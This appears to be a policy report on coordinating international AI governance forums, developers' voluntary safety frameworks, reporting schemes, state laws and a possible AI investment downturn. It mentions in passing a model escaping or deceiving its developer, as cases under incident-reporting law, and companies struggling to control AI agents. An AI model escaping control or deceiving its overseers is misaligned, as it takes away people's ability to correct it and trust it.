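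This took decades, and it had two advantages that AI governance lacks. The United States supported it, and every country had something to gain, because accepting common rules opened other countries' markets. The nearest equivalent in AI would be access to chips and frontier models in return for accepting safety rules, but the United States offers that access mainly to friendly governments. The WTO has also proved easier to block than its reputation suggested. Its appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States refused to let members appoint new judges.

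Environmental treaties are the opposite case. There are hundreds, and when two overlap, neither has to defer to the UN Environment Programme. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. The protocol was therefore adding to global warming, which other treaties existed to reduce, and governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment that corrected this.

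A similar conflict could arise over open AI models, which WAICO promotes but a US-China deal on non-state actors might limit. Each policy makes sense for its own purpose, but the two could work against each other for years.

Climate policy is a more disputed precedent. Roberts and colleagues argue that progress came after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, when governments relied less on a single global bargain and encouraged action by cities, companies and individual states. Camelli and de Mooij argue almost the opposite, that climate policy advanced only once governments gathered scattered efforts into one framework. The Paris Agreement gives some support to both views, because it is a single agreement with nearly universal membership but each government chooses its own target. A similar agreement on AI might combine common reporting with national rules. It would suit capacity-building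 or transparency better than severe risks, where one country's weak pledge could endanger all the others.

### Five proposals

| Proposal | Who must agree | Cost | What it would fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 coordinating committee | Every G20 member | Permanent staff and a budget | Weak links between the United States, China and the EU |
| UN Dialogue as a meeting point | Most UN members, and donors | Moderate: meetings, travel and staff | Small states' absence; forums' ignorance of one another's work |
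| Secretariat for the AI summits | The next few hosts | A small team | Forgotten promises |
| Shared definitions and reporting formats | Technical officials and the companies that report | Low, since the OECD has much of the material | Repeated paperwork; incident counts that don't match |
| Division of labour by function | Members of every forum | Little money, but hosts lose freedom | Repetition |

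**G20 committee.** A policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative proposes a permanent committee of leaders and non-government representatives, with co-chairs who change every year. The committee would look for gaps and conflicts in existing rules, give early warning of new risks and connect the G20 with other institutions, but it would not issue rules. The brief acknowledges that the need for consensus and extra money might prevent this, and suggests starting with a voluntary forum. The full committee has very little chance while the United States opposes new AI oversight bodies. Britain could start the voluntary forum in 2027 without anyone's permission, but it would achieve little if American and Chinese officials stayed away.

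**UN Dialogue.** The UN already wants the Dialogue to connect other initiatives. Its programme for the first meeting set aside 90 minutes for comparing existing initiatives, in addition to the closing discussion, but that is only enough time to introduce them. A better model may be for forums to share their conclusions beforehand, which takes almost no effort. Before the first meeting, the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, suggested the conclusions of its own 2025 meeting as an input to the Dialogue in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

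Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to do much more. Over 24 months, governments would negotiate a global roadmap with six annexes. One would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Another would be a paper by the Secretary-General that maps existing bodies and compares three ways to coordinate them: a council, a mechanism between UN agencies and an observatory. Camelli and de Mooij expect resistance from governments invested in the G7's process and the AI summits. The Dialogue is also not a negotiating forum, so the full plan would probably need a new mandate. The Secretary-General's paper would be much easier to produce than the full roadmap, and governments could use it when they review the Dialogue's future.

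**Summit secretariat.** A small permanent team could publish what governments promised at each AI summit, ask them what they had done and brief the next host. The series has no charter, so Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the next two hosts, could set up the team themselves. The International AI Safety Report has its own secretariat, which suggests that such work can continue when the host changes. Money might be a problem, since Netzwoche described the Geneva summit's budget as rather small. The larger obstacle is that a host might not want to pay a team to follow up on the host's own promises.

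**Shared definitions.** Tanner and colleagues reported that experts at the Brookings discussion in April 2026 wanted common terms for AI incidents, with near misses separated from actual failures. The experts also proposed guides for matching frameworks, which would cover the G7 code of conduct and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. One participant said that technical systems need shared formats to exchange information, while laws only need to be compatible and can continue to reflect different policies.

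The OECD is the obvious place for this work because it already collects policies from more than 80 countries. Roberts and colleagues propose that the G20 delegate projects to it, so that countries outside the OECD have a reason to accept the results. Their precedent is international tax, where the G20 gave the OECD much of the technical work. But Camelli and de Mooij treat tax as a warning, because a separate UN process has caused friction with the OECD's. Governments may still argue about who should be in charge even if delegation produces a common method.

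Cihon and colleagues also suggest that the OECD or the UN regularly review whether the forums' rules conflict, whether their staff cooperate and whether anyone is dealing with the gaps. Such a review would also show whether a central body had become necessary. It could begin with existing texts and a survey of officials, and no government would have to change its policy first.

**Division of labour.** Csernatoni proposed in 2024 that each forum specialise. The summits would take fast-moving, high-risk technology and press for binding treaties, the Council of Europe would handle human rights, and the UN would work on unequal access. The next two summit declarations instead left out severe risks, while the UN's panel warned of catastrophic outcomes. Such a plan is hard to enforce because no authority can assign subjects to the forums, and each new summit host can change the agenda.

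A smaller arrangement might last one year. In 2027, Switzerland could take responsibility for a common definition of a serious incident, and Britain for the rules on reporting one. The two governments could agree to that by letter before the UN meets in May.

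## What leverage the forums have over AI developers

None of the forums can fine an AI company or stop it from releasing a model, though a government sometimes can. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The forums can influence developers only indirectly, by changing what they gain or lose when they cooperate.

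### A rule for when a developer complies

Suppose governments ask a developer to hold back a new model for a month while outsiders test it. A simple rule predicts that the developer will agree when

c < p × s + b

Agreeing costs the developer c, mostly in lost sales. If it refuses or cheats, it has a chance p of being caught and then suffering a penalty s, such as a fine, a lost contract or bad publicity. Cooperating brings it a benefit b, such as customers' trust or goodwill from regulators.

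The table applies the rule to invented numbers, in millions of dollars. In the first row, c is 10, p is 0.1, s is 20 and b is 1. Each later row changes only one term.

| Route (invented numbers) | Term that changes | p × s + b | c | Does the developer agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request and nothing more | None | 0.1 × 20 + 1 = 3 | 10 | No |
| Public pledge | b rises to 3 | 0.1 × 20 + 3 = 5 | 10 | No |
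| Published reports | p rises to 0.2 | 0.2 × 20 + 1 = 5 | 10 | No |
| Access for government testers | p rises to 0.4 | 0.4 × 20 + 1 = 9 | 10 | No |
| Technical standard | c falls to 6 | 0.1 × 20 + 1 = 3 | 6 | No |
| National law | s rises to 100 | 0.1 × 100 + 1 = 11 | 10 | Yes |

With these numbers, the law is the only route that is enough by itself, but weaker routes can be enough when combined. With both the standard and the testers, c is 6 and the other side is 9, so the developer agrees without any law. A law also does little if it is rarely enforced. If p fell to 0.02, the national law would give 0.02 × 100 + 1 = 3, no better than a request.

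The rule leaves out harm to other people. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the losses would fall on strangers, and s would include only the losses that courts, regulators and customers could impose on the developer. So a decision that is sensible for the developer can be terrible for everyone else. Some executives care about those strangers, and the rule can count that concern as part of b, but governments can't rely on it.

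### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the companies would manage severe risks, be accountable for doing so and be open about their methods.

The signatories' main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company states which risks it would find intolerable, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model comes close to posing one. In the extreme case, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

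Many companies missed the deadline. About a week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by December 2025. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, according to METR (2025). The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published nothing. Mistral and Zhipu, which now goes by Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026. The commitments set no penalty for failing to publish, so the only sanction was any embarrassment a company felt.

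Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, also scored the 12 frameworks. They marked each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then took a weighted average. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from leaving out commitments that a competitor has already written down, rather than from unsolved science.

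The frameworks are weakest where they would restrict a company most. Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about big decisions like pausing development. An outsider can hardly catch a company breaking such a promise, so p, the chance of being caught, is close to zero.

The scores have limits. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores also don't measure whether companies follow their frameworks. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework.

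The Seoul summit can't have caused the first of these frameworks, because several companies began publishing them in September 2023, eight months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers, both had one before the summit. The deadline more plausibly prompted later and smaller signatories to publish theirs. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, have published no framework. This fits that explanation, but companies that were willing to write a framework were probably also more willing to sign.

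### Promises to pause

Developers have weakened their promise to stop at a danger threshold more than their other promises. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

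The change is defensible because a developer that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the world may be no safer if those rivals are less careful. But no developer will pause if each waits for the others to do so first.

A forum could help by getting all the developers to promise at the same time. In the invented example, suppose c falls from 10 to 4 when every rival also has to delay. The public pledge would then be enough, because it brought the other side to 5. The Seoul commitments were a similar attempt, but they did not include every major developer, and each company set its own thresholds.

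### How nine developers compare

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than their frameworks. Seven outside experts assessed nine developers on 37 indicators, from benchmark results to protection for whistleblowers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They gave letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged these into an overall grade for each company. The table shows the overall grades beside each company's record on three voluntary schemes: the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima reports and the EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act.

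| Developer | Signed at or after Seoul | Published a framework | Filed a Hiroshima report | EU Code of Practice | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Declined | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | No public position | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | No public position | D− |
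| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Signed the safety chapter only | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Signed | F |

The three companies that joined all three schemes have the best grades, partly because joining each scheme is one of the indicators used for grading. The indicators also include answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. Mistral signed two of the three schemes and came last, so signing is weak evidence of how carefully a company works.

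Signing a pledge may mainly show which companies were already following its terms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, using public evidence up to December 2024. The six highest scorers, all at 66% or above, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The seven companies that signed first generally scored higher than those that signed later. The two largest groups of signatories had each had more than 15 months to act, so the study suggested that the first group's business practices had fitted the promises better from the start.

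If so, c was already low for the companies that volunteered, and the pledge changed less than the scores suggest. Public promises haven't steadily made developers more open either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' transparency about their models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's reporting framework, named after the 2023 Hiroshima summit, asks companies how they apply the G7's code of conduct. It opened in February 2025 with 39 questions in seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD runs it and publishes every answer in full. According to *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a company is eligible, has answered all the questions and has supplied working links, but do not assess whether the answers are true.

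Companies filed 25 reports in 2025. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, read 24 of them, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some large developers mostly referred readers to documents they had already published.

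Companies still had reasons to take part. Bogen and colleagues found that the exercise made some of them sort out who was responsible for what. Business customers could also use the reports to compare suppliers. Salesforce, a software company, makes the commercial case in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. These benefits all add to b. Even so, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had advised on the framework's design filed a report.

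The OECD launched a second version in late May 2026, aimed especially at small and medium-sized firms, and more than 50 companies had pledged to use it, according to OECD (2026). It combines tick-boxes with written answers, which makes reports easier to compare. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counted 31 reports between June and September. The OECD's next full analysis will include companies that file by 15 January 2027.

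The new format does produce clearer findings. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, and that 20 of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. A customer could now ask the other 18 why they did not describe doing this.

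The update changes little for frontier developers, though, because the OECD still doesn't check their answers. G7 digital ministers might be able to fix this. In May they welcomed the new version and said France would begin talks with the OECD and the international network of government testing institutes, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. If those institutes checked even a small sample of answers each year, giving a false one would be much riskier.

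Making reports compulsory would be a bigger step. When Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, without requiring cuts, those companies reduced emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). AI is a harder case because there is no unit for a model's risk that is the same at every company, as a tonne of carbon dioxide is.

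When companies can choose what to disclose, they tend to report on safer subjects. Saeri and colleagues coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. They estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none of these risks. Among the companies in the sample that develop general-purpose AI, 85% mentioned discrimination but only 15% mentioned misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend). The sample omits developers that were not publicly traded in December 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, a compulsory report would need a fixed list of risks, or companies could leave out the awkward ones.

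### Government testers and technical standards

Testers can find things that a company would leave out of a report. Four developers agreed around the time of the Bletchley Park summit to let governments test models before release, but Computer Weekly reported that three of them had not given Britain's institute that access by late April 2024. The American testing body, now called CAISI, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

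A US executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order rules out any compulsory licence. Tanner and colleagues noted that the order doesn't explain what officials should evaluate in that time, beyond whether a model is powerful enough to be covered.

Access raises p, but it has less effect if the testers can't act on what they find. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that external testing of a model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A test before public release would come too late to prevent any harm that began in the laboratory. The institute's reviewers also worried that developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay some of their outside testers. A government institute with its own budget avoids that problem.

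Governments don't always use their leverage to make AI safer. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. This use of contracts rewards developers for removing restrictions. Anthropic had already lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

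Technical standards influence developers mostly by lowering the cost of compliance. If several countries accept the same test, a developer runs it only once. A standard can also raise p, because an inspector can compare a company's work with a written specification instead of arguing about what "appropriate" means. In 2026, European standards bodies approved the first of a series of standards to support the AI Act, but the full set may not take effect until August 2027 or later. The Code of Practice serves in their place until then.

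### From a promise to a legal duty

The safety framework is an example of a voluntary practice that became law. Companies invented it in 2023, governments at the Seoul summit asked more companies to adopt it, and legislators in Europe and the United States then required it.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have to show regulators a framework that it did not publish by the Seoul signatories' deadline. Meta declined to sign but must still obey the Act. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

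California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Its maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

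Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones, as many had already done. Vague wording is legally safest because a company can break a promise to pause at a measurable threshold, but not a statement that it "may consider" pausing.

Outside audits could reduce this problem, because an auditor would be more likely than a reader of a company's website to challenge a vague promise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a reviewer could turn each promise into specific controls and check whether the company follows them. An Illinois law will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

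The state laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, so the laws can require something the company had not promised. But they define critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a harmless escape unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

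The summits probably helped these laws along, but there is little evidence that they caused them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the summits. California legislators introduced an earlier bill requiring written safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, though the governor vetoed it. The clearest sign of influence is that SB 53's reporting provisions, as Tanner and colleagues reported, draw on the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley Park. The Seoul summit may also have made the laws easier to pass, because a company that has already published a framework has less reason to fight a duty to publish one.

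This suggests that the forums have a modest but useful role. They can spread a practice and give legislators common wording, but a parliament or state legislature has to set the penalty. A government that endorses a principle abroad but opposes the matching law at home does not increase the forums' leverage over developers.

### Developers at the table

Developers also influence the forums, both through their executives' seats at the Évian lunch and on the AI for Good commission and through technical guidance. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance on how to carry out safety frameworks, and its member companies score well on their promises. This could mean that the guidance is good, or that the industry has helped define what counts as good performance.

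Developers have also offered the G7 a set of AI standards. In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (July 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued that governments should accept the offer only if the standards are made enforceable. In terms of the rule, a standard that developers write themselves lowers c, but without enforcement it does not change p or s.

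The most ambitious proposal came from OpenAI on 30 November 2026, the day Britain announced its plan for a Manchester Compact. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on which a lower score means better prediction.

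Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. That could add abilities that would barely show up in a test of text prediction.

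One reading is that governments are getting expertise they need. Few officials could have found the flaws in perplexity within four days, and Anthropic's figures gave outsiders evidence that only the company had. The UN's panel found that assurance of safety still depends largely on developers' goodwill, so a forum that excluded developers would know less about the models it was discussing.

The other reading is capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry. A company that helps choose a measure can favour one on which it does well or its rivals do badly. The Future of Life Institute also found that reassuring public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match those companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced rivals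 in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither company defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

A developer may sincerely want a limit and still prefer the version that burdens it least. Governments can judge a developer's proposal by which term of the rule it changes. The proposal deserves more trust if the developer agrees to let outsiders inspect its work or accepts a penalty for breaking the limit, because either would burden the developer. Governments should ask for more if the proposal only makes compliance cheaper or improves the company's reputation.

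OpenAI's plan could pass or fail this test, depending on who judges whether the safeguards are adequate. If developers judge their own safeguards, the plan would have the same weakness as the Seoul frameworks. Before the Manchester summit, Britain could ask both companies to let its AI Security Institute check their measurements and publish the results.

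## What a fall in AI investment would change

A downturn in AI investment, meaning a large and lasting fall in the money available for AI companies, chips and data centres, would probably turn the forums' attention towards money and jobs and away from severe risks. It would give governments more leverage over a struggling developer only if they attached conditions to its rescue. AI investment was still growing in December 2026, so these conclusions are mostly inferences from how governments and companies behave now and from two earlier crashes.

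### Where investment stands

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined spending plans for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion that month, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity by other companies rather than weak demand. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, reported strong growth in their cloud businesses (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*).

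More of this money is now borrowed. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It estimates their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. An off-balance-sheet commitment can arise when a separate company borrows to build a data centre and the technology company promises to rent it or cover losses. Outsiders then struggle to tell who would have to pay if the data centre earned too little.

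Anthropic has had no trouble raising money. Its initial public offering in November raised $81 billion, and on 4 December the shares traded 45% above their offer price. The main doubts are about OpenAI. Its annualised revenue, an estimate that extends a recent period's sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected.

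OpenAI is also struggling to complete a funding round. It cut the target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027.

These figures may reflect competition more than weak demand for AI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. Even so, investors treated OpenAI's slowdown as bad news for other companies. On 4 December shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, although that was also a reaction to its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee the day before.

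### What the financial authorities fear

Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the G20's financial watchdog, warned at a meeting in Basel on 16 and 17 November that borrowers might default if AI companies' values or revenues fell short of expectations, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). A year earlier, the FSB had been more worried about the high prices of AI shares. The shift in concern from share prices to debt matters because a default can bring down the borrower's lenders, whereas losses on shares mostly stay with the shareholders.

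The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a developer that spends the money on the same chipmaker's products. The Bank thinks these connections make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. It also credits AI investment with supporting global growth, so a sharp fall in that investment could hurt economies even if no bank failed.

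The European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve flagged similar risks in November (Central Banking, *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble*, 2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, said AI investment could endanger financial stability if markets overvalue the returns, profits arrive late or the public loses trust in the technology (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). Central banks are responsible for looking for weaknesses, many of which never cause a crisis, so these warnings are not forecasts of a crash.

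### Share prices, credit and technical progress

A fall in share prices mostly changes what companies are worth on paper. Companies on the Nasdaq, the American exchange that lists many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November. They then recovered part of it, and the effect on other markets was limited. A longer fall would do more damage to a developer that needs to sell shares. OpenAI plans to sell shares in 2027, while Anthropic has already raised its money.

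In a credit squeeze, lenders charge more or stop lending. Data-centre operators would suffer first because they have to refinance their debts and usually have few other businesses to fall back on. Higher interest rates could cause a squeeze even if AI companies met all their targets. Central Banking reported that some Federal Reserve policymakers floated a half-point rise for December. Governments would also pay the higher rates when they borrowed, so they would have less to spend on rescues.

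If technical progress halted, new models would no longer be much more capable than old ones, though the UN Scientific Panel's figures on AI agents show no sign of this. Investors would have less reason to pay for ever larger data centres, but existing models could still help hackers and fraudsters. Cheaper competitors would catch up, so many more companies would have models of the same ability. Governments would then have less need for thresholds for future models and more need for rules on how people use existing ones.

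Investment and progress can also move in opposite directions. If good models became so cheap that developers couldn't earn back what they spend on training, share prices would crash even as AI spread faster than before. Developers already face some of this pressure, since Google's latest model has been taking customers from OpenAI and Amazon has released one that anyone can download. A summit host who took falling share prices as proof that AI had been overrated could therefore give AI governance less attention just as AI use was growing faster.

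### Investment pledges at the summits

Governments now also use the AI summits to announce investment. Around the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. A year later in New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said infrastructure pledges totalled more than $250 billion.

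These totals are hard to compare with money later spent. They cover several years, combine firm contracts with statements of intent, and may include projects that companies would have built anyway. Governments also left the sums out of the summit declarations, so the next host has no agreed list to check. France and India can publish progress figures, but each would be assessing its own results. A fair account of what was delivered would list every project, the amount due each year and the amount paid, and would separate new money from old.

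The pledges also look smaller beside the companies' ordinary spending. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested nearly as much in three months of 2026 as the total pledged in New Delhi, which companies are supposed to spend over years. Most of that investment depends on customers, electricity and cheap credit, and a summit may only affect when and with whom a company announces it.

In a downturn, companies could quietly drop many of the pledges, because the declarations do not bind them. Hosts would also lose an easy way to show success. Switzerland's plan to use its 2027 summit to attract investors would look awkward if investors were leaving. The Swiss government might then focus more on trustworthy and responsible use. It might equally try harder to reassure investors and be even less willing to discuss new rules.

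### What would rise on the agenda and what would fall

Financial stability would almost certainly move up the agenda. The G20 is better prepared to handle it than most AI subjects, because its finance ministers already meet regularly and the FSB gives them a permanent staff. AI is among the FSB's priorities for 2027, together with stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of a currency), lending outside banks, and cross-border payments. These priorities partly reflect who holds the G20 presidency. Jones reported for Reuters in November 2025 that modernising regulation was among the FSB's top priorities for the year of the American presidency.

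Most of the FSB's published work on AI concerns banks that use the technology, rather than AI companies that borrow. In October, at the request of the US presidency, it issued 12 practices for financial firms, including human oversight and better control of the risks of depending on outside AI suppliers. After a crash, ministers would probably ask it to do more on borrowing, for instance by finding out which funds and insurers hold data-centre debt. That information would be useful, but it couldn't be used to judge whether a model was safe.

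Jobs would also move up the agenda, because governments would face layoffs at AI companies and on building sites on top of any jobs AI itself was replacing. The UN Scientific Panel's conflicting evidence from the United States and Denmark suggests that officials would struggle to tell which losses came from the fall in investment and which from AI.

Unused data centres would be a newer subject for these forums. Local governments might be left with power lines built for customers that never came, and lenders might own buildings full of chips that they don't know how to run. The surplus could help poorer countries, since bankrupt operators sell computing power cheaply. A UN fund or a development bank could buy some of it for universities, but it would have to act quickly because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years.

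Public funding would also become more prominent, as companies asked governments for loans, guarantees and contracts. High public debt would limit how much support governments could give, and the Bank of England warns that such debt is already reducing their capacity to respond to shocks.

Funding for capacity-building would probably fall. Much of what the forums offer poorer countries depends on donations and on voluntary help from technology companies, both of which are easy to cut in a bad year. The UN's AI bodies are especially exposed to such cuts because they already rely on donors. China could gain influence if it paid for WAICO's work while Western companies withdrew.

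The effect on discussion of severe risks is less clear. The summits dropped the subject during a boom, so plentiful investment evidently wasn't enough to keep it on the agenda. In a crash, leaders would have even less time for it, and some would argue that a collapsing industry can't be dangerous. But a government that no longer feared losing an investment race might find it easier to discuss limits.

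Finance ministers could also keep some severe risks under discussion. When Bailey warned them about AI cyberattacks in August, he also asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several companies (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The Bank of England also discusses recent incidents in which companies had trouble controlling AI agents. But finance ministers have little reason to discuss biological weapons, or a loss of control over AI that doesn't affect the banks.

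This competition for attention would affect Britain most, as the G20's next host. If markets crashed in the spring of 2027, the leaders' meeting in Manchester could turn into a financial summit, and the Manchester Compact might shrink to a paragraph. Prime Minister Andy Burnham could try to connect the Compact to the financial agenda by arguing that investors also want developers to disclose serious incidents.

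### A rich developer and a dependent one

A developer complies when the cost of complying (c) is less than the expected penalty for refusing (p × s) plus the benefit of cooperating (b). A downturn would affect every term, and would affect rich and dependent companies differently.

Alphabet, for example, has plenty of cash. It earns money from search, advertising and cloud services, and plans to invest between $195 billion and $205 billion this year. If AI investment fell, it could keep developing models while weaker rivals slowed down, so it might lose fewer customers by holding back a model for a month. But it wouldn't need a public loan, so governments would have nothing new to offer it. Their leverage would still come from fines, contracts and access to their markets.

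OpenAI depends much more on outside capital. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that it has also promised to buy about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current annualised revenue.

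OpenAI had over $130 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for about three years at the rate it expects to use cash in 2027. That forecast may prove too low, though, as this year's did, and new investors want to see growth. If funding became scarce, a month's delay to a new model could make OpenAI miss a revenue target and lose a funding round, so the delay would hurt it more than it would hurt Alphabet.

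The table starts from the invented numbers used earlier, where p × s + b was $3 million for a simple request and $11 million under a national law.

| Situation (invented numbers) | c | Request alone | National law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either company before the squeeze | 10 | 3: refuses | 11: agrees |
| Cash-rich company in a squeeze | 7 | 3: refuses | 11: agrees |
| Dependent company in a squeeze, no public money | 14 | 3: refuses | 11: refuses |
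| Dependent company, public money worth 12 if it agrees | 14 | 15: agrees | 23: agrees |
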